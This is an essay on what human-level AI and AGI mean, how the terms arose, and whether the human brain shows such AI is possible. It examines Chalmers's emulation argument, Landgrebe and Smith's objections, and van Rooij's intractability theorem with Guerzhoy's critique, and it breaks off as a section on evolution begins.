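# Human-level AI and the human brain: why AGI is defined by human intelligence, and where the comparison fails

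## What is human-level AI, and how did it become the goal?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that performs cognitive tasks as well as people do, regardless of how it works. It has been an aim of computer science since the 1950s, and the human brain is the usual evidence that the aim makes sense. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, and it too is usually measured against human ability. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. Yampolskiy (2020) objects to this in *Human ≠ AGI*, arguing that people are not general intelligences themselves.

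Neither term has an agreed threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives several definitions. In one, the threshold is the average human. Under another, real human-level AI would imply that machines could take over most of the tasks people do for pay. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Voss and Jovanović require AGI to have human-level thought but not human senses or dexterity, an idea they name after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking.

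In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of answers for general readers, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the name "artificial intelligence", wrote that there was "not yet" a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence. He explained that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence but not others, so they could not say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. On this view, the field uses human intelligence as a temporary standard because it lacks a general theory of intelligence.

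The brain also serves as an existence proof, a known example showing that something is possible but not how to make it. A flying bird, for instance, shows that heavier-than-air flight is possible, but someone who has seen one still has nearly all the work of building an aeroplane left to do.

### Human-level and human-like

Human-like AI works by processes resembling human thought, whether or not it performs as well as people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, describe being human-like and being human-level as logically independent. A system may match human performance using very different methods, or have a human-like organisation and perform far worse.

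Chess is the clearest case. According to McCarthy, a human player divides a position into parts, analyses each part, and then works out how the parts interact. The chess programs of his day treated the position as a whole and made up for lacking this mechanism with enormous amounts of computation. He estimated that a machine had to examine 200 million positions per second to beat a world champion this way. Such a machine plays above human level but not as a human does, and because it can do nothing else, it is not human-level AI in the full sense.

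McCarthy thought the difference in method was a problem. He argued that whenever a computer needs vast computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. He complained that competition and commerce had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing. But he thought researchers could use methods that nobody has observed in people. His goal was human-level performance, and imitating people was one possible way to reach it.

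### From Turing's test to expert systems

McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* traces the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence to a 1947 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing's better-known 1950 article, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a test for comparing a machine with a person. An observer communicates with both by teletype, so that appearance and voice don't reveal which is which. Both try to convince the observer that they are human. Turing argued that we should consider the machine intelligent if it can keep fooling a knowledgeable observer.

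McCarthy pointed out that a machine that passes Turing's test is intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail because it knows too little about people to imitate one. The result also depends on the judge, since some people readily credit a rather dumb program with intelligence. Turing set a goal in his 1950 article but did not say what a programmer would have to do to reach it.

The field got its name five years later from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems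 now reserved for humans". They conceded that the computers of 1955 might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs. They also planned to study how artificial neurons might be arranged to form concepts.

According to Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, the group shared a vision of what computers could do, but not a method or a theory. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name was a marketing term from the start, used to package diverse problems in a way that would appeal to a funder, and that calling the computability of intelligence a "conjecture" let the proposers avoid supporting it. She has a point, since the closest the proposal comes to an argument is the remark that if a machine can do a job, a programmer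 can make a computer simulate that machine. That helps only if the mind is a machine in the relevant sense, which is the point in dispute. Still, a conjecture can be a sensible basis for research, and nobody in 1955 could have proved this one.

Bold forecasts followed. In a speech he published with Allen Newell in 1958, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage. It also quotes I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine", also by comparison with people, as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted in his 1967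 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this optimism. Voss and Jovanović write that McCarthy expected thinking machines within months, but the Dartmouth proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more of its problems in a summer.

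According to McCarthy, Newell and Simon were the first to start programming computers for general intelligence, in 1954. Their General Problem Solver treated every problem as turning one expression into another using a fixed set of allowed steps. McCarthy thought Newell and Simon were too optimistic because this idea of what human-level intelligence requires was too limited.

McCarthy (2004) said in a talk on the logical road to human-level AI that all the early workers took human level as the goal, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals "came along in the 1970s". Its typical product was the expert system, a program meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one domain. MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended treatments, and within its limits it did better than medical students and practising doctors. Those limits were severe, because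 MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, doctors, hospitals or death. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) described such programs as impressive in their own domain but "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind.

Voss and Jovanović describe the same shift in terms of whether the programmer or the system has the intelligence. The original aim was a system that has the intelligence itself and can adapt when its goals or circumstances change. In narrow AI, which solves one type of problem at a time, much of the intelligence belongs to the programmer who works out how to solve it.

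McCarthy went on using the phrase "human-level AI" for that original aim. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) complained that slow progress and the demand for usable products had led many people to redefine AI in ways that ruled out human level, because they left to humans part of the work that a human-level program would have to do. That part was deciding what is relevant. He liked to illustrate it with an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between top and bottom, but a student might also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Nobody can list in advance all the common-sense knowledge that a grader might need. Almost all AI programs worked only where a person had drawn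 up such a list beforehand, and McCarthy thought they could not reach human level until they could work without one.

### Two coinages of "AGI"

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in place of human intelligence at almost every stage of industrial or military work.

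Gubrud wrote that engineers might model such systems on the brain but did not have to, and that the systems did not need to be conscious or have any other ability that their work did not call for. They only had to be able to replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He also thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean exceeding it, because a machine that reasoned like a person would do so without fatigue, with direct access to fast calculation and databases, and in as many copies as factories could make. He expected real systems to be only roughly human in form and to bypass human equivalence.

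The paper had little influence on the vocabulary of AI researchers, who got the term another way. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book on how to build AI that would match or exceed people across a broad range of abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". A few years later, someone told Goertzel that Gubrud had used the term earlier. Voss and Jovanović instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. The accounts agree on the year the term was coined, the book it was for and the purpose, which was to return to the original vision of AI. They differ on the book's date, which Goertzel gives as 2005 and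 Voss and Jovanović list as 2007.

Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred term, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting label for a program like the chess champion Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admitted that the word also had a drawback, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

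A research community formed around the term. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel described a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a conference in Memphis in 2008. At the workshop, he found that many AI researchers already had ambitions to build human-level AI but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. He also wanted the meetings to be neutral about method, because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular approach.

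So "general" meant broad rather than narrow, and did not by itself specify how capable the system had to be. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser treats breadth and level as separate dimensions. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) as general but barely articulate. In practice, the people who revived the term set the level at human. Voss and Jovanović define AGI by "the general cognitive capabilities typical for humans", and one of the meanings that Goertzel lists in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) is a capacity for roughly the same sort of general intelligence as people have. Yet Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Later researchers tried to define the threshold formally, but the loose usage persisted.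 The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test.

### Four roles of the brain

In this history the brain does several different jobs, and an argument that succeeds in one of them may fail in another.

The brain is a physical object that produces human intelligence, which supports the claim that human-level AI is possible but does not show that engineers have the skill to build it. McCarthy went further when he asserted that "There's nothing humans can do that humans can't make computers do", basing this claim on science's record of solving difficult problems.

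The brain is also a source of designs. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes AGI that engineers build from the ground up, AGI that loosely follows the principles of the brain, and whole brain emulation, which would copy a brain in software. The brain partly inspired artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, and *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023) credits these networks with reviving interest in AI after a period of scarce funding. But accepting the brain as proof that human-level AI is possible does not require imitating it, and Gubrud saw no need to. McCarthy thought that studying humans and studying the problems the world presents should both eventually succeed, and described the two approaches as a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

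Human intelligence can also serve as a measure of success, which defines the goal without implying how to reach it. A measure that works for people can work badly for machines. McCarthy's example was repeating back a long string of digits. In children, this ability goes along with other intellectual abilities, but even the most limited computer has it in full.

Finally, forecasters use the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Gubrud relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computer power in 1988 and predicted that machines would match human brains, for the same cost, within a few decades. Such a forecast also assumes that computing power is what machines lack. McCarthy rejected that assumption because he thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, if only someone had known how to program them. Since new ideas were needed, he thought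 nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, and his estimate in 2004 was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

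## Does the human brain show that human-level AI is possible?

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He said in an interview that he defines it this way because "the human brain is the only existence proof that we know of" for general intelligence, perhaps anywhere in the universe (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*).

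The brain is certainly an instance of intelligence, but not of artificial intelligence, so drawing conclusions about AI from it takes an argument. How strong that argument must be depends on the conclusion, and people who cite the brain often have several conclusions in mind at once.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Flight is a useful comparison because we know how it turned out. Someone watching gulls in 1890 could have drawn four different conclusions about flying machines.

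The gulls prove only the most modest conclusion, that flying machines are possible. A bolder conclusion is that engineers can build one, but for that they needed a light enough engine and a way to steer, which they might never have found. Many inventors also concluded that the machine would have to work like a bird, and built flapping wings, but the aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 had fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. Birds had been flying for more than a hundred million years by then, so nobody could have predicted the date from their existence.

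People often claim that human-level AI is possible, that engineers can build it, that they will need a brain-like design to do so, and that it will arrive by some date. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Hassabis, for instance, has no doubt that foundation models, the large trained networks behind today's AI products, will form the backbone of AGI, but he thinks it is an open question whether making them bigger will be enough.

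The comparison with birds is imperfect because nobody in 1890 suspected that gulls flew by anything but physical means, whereas some serious thinkers suspect that minds involve something no machine could have. So even the claim that human-level AI is possible at all needs a defence.

### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers broke the step from brains to machines into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. In outline, his emulation argument runs:

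1. The brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. Therefore AI will exist before long, unless something stops people from using that ability.

In Chalmers's argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, so a heart counts as well as a clock. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of someone's brain would have to behave as such a person might, but it would not have to predict what that person will say on a particular day. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things that might stop people, including disasters, a lack of interest and a deliberate decision not to go ahead.

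The conclusion is therefore that people will have the ability to build human-level AI by some very loosely specified date, which is a stronger claim than that it is possible. Chalmers kept the date separate when he gave his own forecast in 2010. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He expected the main obstacle to be finding the right algorithms, which he thought nobody had come close to doing.

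Chalmers uses emulation to show that at least one route to human-level AI exists, which doesn't imply that the first human-level AI will be an emulated brain. He lists other routes, including machine learning and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and compete over many generations. He doubts only that programmers will succeed by writing an intelligent program from scratch. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries on the article, adds that learning and artificial evolution may take a route quite unlike that of human intelligence.

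His second argument is that engineers should be able to produce what blind evolution produced. By 2012 he treated it only as a supporting argument, partly because it may be subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds containing observers get observed. His case therefore rests mainly on the emulation argument, and critics have objected to each of its premises.

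### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers draws his main support for this premise from biology. Every other organ in the body appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are more sophisticated than any machine. He relied on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules (one that never contradicts itself) rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought that a machine limited to such rules could not prove the statement, while a person could see that it is true. But the person can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules as complicated as those that might govern a human brain.

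The physicist Roger Penrose also drew on Gödel, and concluded that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus instead denied that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules, the way the AI programs of his time did.

Chalmers replies to all three that the argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer, or even a computer. Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system, though not an algorithmic one. If he is right about the quantum processes, engineers could in principle build devices that use them. Similarly, Dreyfus can accept that the brain is a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, in which case engineers could build mechanisms of that kind. Chalmers's example was connectionist processing, the kind that artificial neural networks use. Those networks now run on ordinary computers, so on this reading Dreyfus's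 objection is strong against symbolic programming but weak against AI in general.

In his commentary, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord went further, arguing that people can compute things that a Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer, cannot, and that AI will never get beyond Turing machines. Chalmers sees little reason to believe the claim about people. But if it is true and people are natural systems, then some natural process gives them this extra power, and he sees no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use it too.

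I think this answers the objection to possibility, but it leaves open the practical question of whether ordinary computers would be enough. If Penrose were right, human-level AI would need a new kind of device, not just faster versions of today's chips. Anyone who cites the brain to show that data centres can reach human level must therefore also assume that ordinary computation can do whatever the brain does for intelligence. Most researchers accept that assumption, and it is reasonable, but the existence of brains does not establish it.

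The remaining objection is that the brain is not wholly mechanical. A dualist in the tradition of Descartes might hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, and that no artificial system could have a substitute for it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for the strong form that this objection needs. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think its role could not be emulated. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, given how little anyone knows about the brain and consciousness.

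### Will people be able to emulate it?

Chalmers supports his second premise with two arguments. The first is that physicists can simulate microscopic processes as closely as they like, so simulating all the microscopic processes in a machine would emulate the machine. This argument concerns what is possible with unlimited computing power and complete information. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. Only the second argument bears on whether people will ever be able to emulate the machine, and it is an extrapolation from progress so far.

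Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time. Chalmers replied that by 2100 researchers would probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the overall architecture, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He doubted Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might take only decades. He called his own figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they are best read as showing how much time the phrase "before long" can cover.

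Researchers have made real progress, but only with small brains. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, the connections between them. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a computer model in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly start to feed.

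It is encouraging that such a crude model of a neuron worked here, but a feeding response is a small part of what a fly does. A wiring map also leaves out things that a full emulation would probably need, such as how synapses change with experience and how hormones alter the behaviour of whole circuits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of work on worms, flies, fish, mice and people, divides the job into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and simulating brain and body. Nobody has mapped a human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

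So the premise is unproven, and there is little evidence that emulation will produce human-level AI soon. The claim that human-level AI is possible is better supported, because it doesn't depend on anyone completing an emulation.

Other commentators worried that an emulated brain would lack something that brains get from outside. Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. That seems right, though it makes the engineers' job bigger.

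### Would an emulation be intelligent?

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny that a brain emulation would have a mind just because it talked and solved problems as a person would. In Searle's best-known example, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle holds that a computer running a program is in the same position. Block imagined a machine that passes for a person by looking up each reply in a vast stored list, and so behaves intelligently without doing anything that counts as thinking.

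Chalmers believes both are wrong about emulations. He holds that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, not just its outputs, would also duplicate consciousness and understanding. Block's machine is not a counterexample, because a list of replies has nothing like a brain's internal structure.

But he doesn't need to win this dispute, because his argument measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. A machine with the outputs of a brilliant scientist would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Human-level AI is also usually defined by performance, so it could exist even if Searle and Block are completely right. Their objection matters a great deal for other questions, such as whether switching off the machine would harm anyone.

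### Must engineers model a brain before they can match it?

The mathematician and philosopher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a more unusual objection. They accept that the brain is physical, and call their position a version of strict materialism, but they think AGI is impossible because nobody can ever obtain the mathematical models it would require.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computation will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving, depend on context, exchange energy with their surroundings, and have no stable set of possible states. They conclude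 that mathematics can describe these systems only partially and for limited purposes.

The formal part of the case depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long enough run equals the average over all possible runs. As an example of a process that isn't ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

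The average of the two multipliers is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many good rounds as bad ones, and a good round followed by a bad one multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of roughly 5%.

Both figures are correct. If players start with $100 and play twice, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, yet three players in four have lost money. As the game goes on, a shrinking minority of very lucky players keeps the average up while almost everyone else's money falls towards zero. The average is therefore a very poor prediction of how a single player will do.

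Machine learning faces a related problem. A learning system is trained to make few errors on past examples, and the usual mathematical guarantee that it will also make few errors on future ones holds only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this condition because people keep producing situations unlike earlier ones, so no sample of past behaviour is ever adequate.

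Landgrebe and Smith also reject a popular mathematical argument that human-level AI is possible. In 1989 Kurt Hornik and colleagues, and separately George Cybenko, proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. Some people infer from this that a big enough network could represent intelligent behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. It also applies to a fixed function, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one. They are right that the theorem settles very little, because it too shows that something exists without showing how to get it.

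Landgrebe and Smith mainly argue against the strongest form of the simulation argument, which relies on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Proponents of the argument conclude that a computer can simulate the brain, since the brain is such a system. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies.

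- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved, and existing physics supplies only incomplete models of nature.
- The principle concerns systems whose equations and starting state are already known. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings they constantly exchange energy and information with. Nobody has such a model or any way to take the measurements.
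- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system. It would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

The point about measurement is the strongest of these. It seriously weakens the simple version of the emulation argument, which infers directly from "physics is computable" that "people will be able to emulate a brain". But it concerns only what people can find out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they claim, the models are unobtainable in practice. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but they have argued only that engineers can't reach it.

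An emulation also probably wouldn't need to simulate anything like 10²⁶ particles. Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. If intelligence depends on the firing of neurons and the changes in their connections, an emulation can ignore the exact state of every particle, just as a weather forecast ignores the exact position of every air molecule. Whether neurons are the right level of detail is an empirical question, and the fly model is a small piece of evidence that they may be.

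The reply about a single history seems to me mistaken, because a human being is also a single history of a non-ergodic system. We don't expect a colleague to be a predictive model of an open environment. If engineers produced an exact simulation of one competent person, that person's abilities would be running on a computer, and human-level AI would exist.

An AI may not need a model of any brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that no program can "reproduce the behavior" of a complex system. This could mean that no program can predict what a particular person will do, or that no program can do the kinds of thing that people can do. Their evidence mostly supports the first claim, but only the second would rule out human-level AI. Chess programs, for example, beat world champions without modelling their brains.

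Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings will fail whenever circumstances change. The gamble does not support this, since a few lines of code can simulate it, and they concede that it does not generalise to real complex systems. The missing guarantee means only that nobody can prove in advance that a learner will succeed, not that it will fail. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. So a physical system already has the ability, though nobody supplied it with a complete mathematical model of its surroundings. They would have to show that no computer can do whatever the brain does instead, and their argument about models does not show that.

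Their worry about changing circumstances does raise a valid engineering problem, and it can be tested. They expect that machines tested on constantly renewed tasks will fail at anything absent from their training material. But they acknowledge in the same essay that models still achieve measurable, though weaker, results on tests built to keep the answers out of the training data.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

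Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues grant even more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They assume for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, and so that a program with human abilities exists in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and they deny that anyone can find such a program by machine learning.

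van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and no bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves roughly as people do.

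"Roughly" sets a very low bar. Write *B* for the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* for those that a human might show in situation *s*. Someone who picks a behaviour at random will choose a suitable one with probability |*Bₛ*| / |*B*|. Dr. Ingenia's program *A* only has to do slightly better than that:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. If one behaviour in four were suitable, a success rate slightly above 25% would be enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

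van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" states that it is intractable. In computer science, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an intractable problem no such method exists, so small cases may be manageable while larger ones soon demand impossible amounts of time or data.

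The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to this problem is a stream of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

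Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours. She could then test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

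van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from this. Real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, so their problem must be at least as hard. Any AI that they build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests and goes wrong in a huge number of situations. They think that building human abilities one at a time won't help, because if the pieces were easy to make and to assemble, the whole would be easy too.

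### What the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap at the point where Dr. Ingenia switches to the other examples. Her method only had to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance do not come from humans and can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour very well and be useless on these examples, in which case the contradiction never arises.

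The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any such source, which is how van Rooij and colleagues treat it in their technical appendix. But then the theorem is no longer specifically about people. It amounts to the claim that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A standard example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output.

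Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so if the proof worked, it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have been doing this since 2012. He gives an even simpler case, learning to tell whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Machine learning can clearly do this, but the proof would rule it out as well.

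Photographs are learnable because they have structure. Neighbouring points tend to belong to the same object, and a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had built-in assumptions, called an inductive bias, that made them favour patterns with this kind of structure. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too, since sentences follow grammar and chess moves follow the rules of chess. Any proof that people's behaviour is unlearnable would have to account for that structure and for the possibility that some learner has assumptions that suit it.

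Hassabis gives the example of protein folding. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, so searching through all of them would take longer than the age of the universe. But proteins do not fold at random, and DeepMind's AlphaFold system, which learned from about 150,000 known structures, can therefore predict a plausible shape in seconds. Hassabis suspects that most things in nature have similarly learnable patterns, since whatever evolved had to be stable enough to survive. That is a hunch, and it may not extend to human thought. AlphaFold does show, however, that a problem can be solvable even when it has an astronomical number of possible answers.

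van Rooij and colleagues do place one limit on the source of the examples, which is that a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that they attach some importance to this, and van Rooij has defended it publicly. He replies that the limit is far too weak to single out human behaviour. It still admits sources that produce strings of gibberish no person would ever utter. The journal that published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published his criticism in 2026. van Rooij has continued to present the theorem as established, but repeating the result does not close the gap between human behaviour and an arbitrary source.

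One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that this works, because people have limited working memory and need pen and paper to run a complicated algorithm. Learning becomes much easier if the examples include the written steps. Deliberately leaving them out makes the problem hard only in an uninteresting way, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key. Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, and does not claim that it is tractable.

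Van Rooij and colleagues also write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if human-like and human-level meant the same thing, but their formula scores a program on whether it does what a person would do. A chess program that plays better than any human fails by that measure in many positions because it finds moves that people don't. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would leave open whether they can learn to perform as well as people.

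Whether or not the theorem is sound, it covers only one route to human-level AI, in which Dr. Ingenia observes only what people do. Someone who emulates a brain looks inside it and gets information that no amount of observed behaviour would supply.

### If minds are so hard to make, how did Earth make them?

Some critics suggest that human-level minds are intractable to produce by any means, not just by learning. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the existence of people. Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable for any physical process, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or the standard assumption behind claims of intractability is false.

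That assumption is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly (tractable in the sense above), and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but a very large sudoku seems hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, and Hassabis suspects so too, but nobody has proved it. If P did equal NP, many problems that look intractable could be solved quickly, and results like the Ingenia Theorem would rest on a false assumption.

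Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt that P differs from NP before believing in such enormous luck. I would not put it that starkly, because intractability describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, not how hard any one case is. Evolution on Earth had to solve the problem only once, and it had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to work with. A less drastic option is to drop the claim that minds are intractable to produce, which no one has proved.

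His point does not count against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution produced the first human minds without such examples. Whether engineers can match evolution's process depends on how much of its success was luck.

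## Does evolution's success show that engineers can succeed?

Mutation and natural selection produced the human brain without foresight. People can plan, run experiments and learn from one another's failures, so it seems they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Proponents of this evolutionary argument want to show that engineers can build human-level AI, not only that it is possible.

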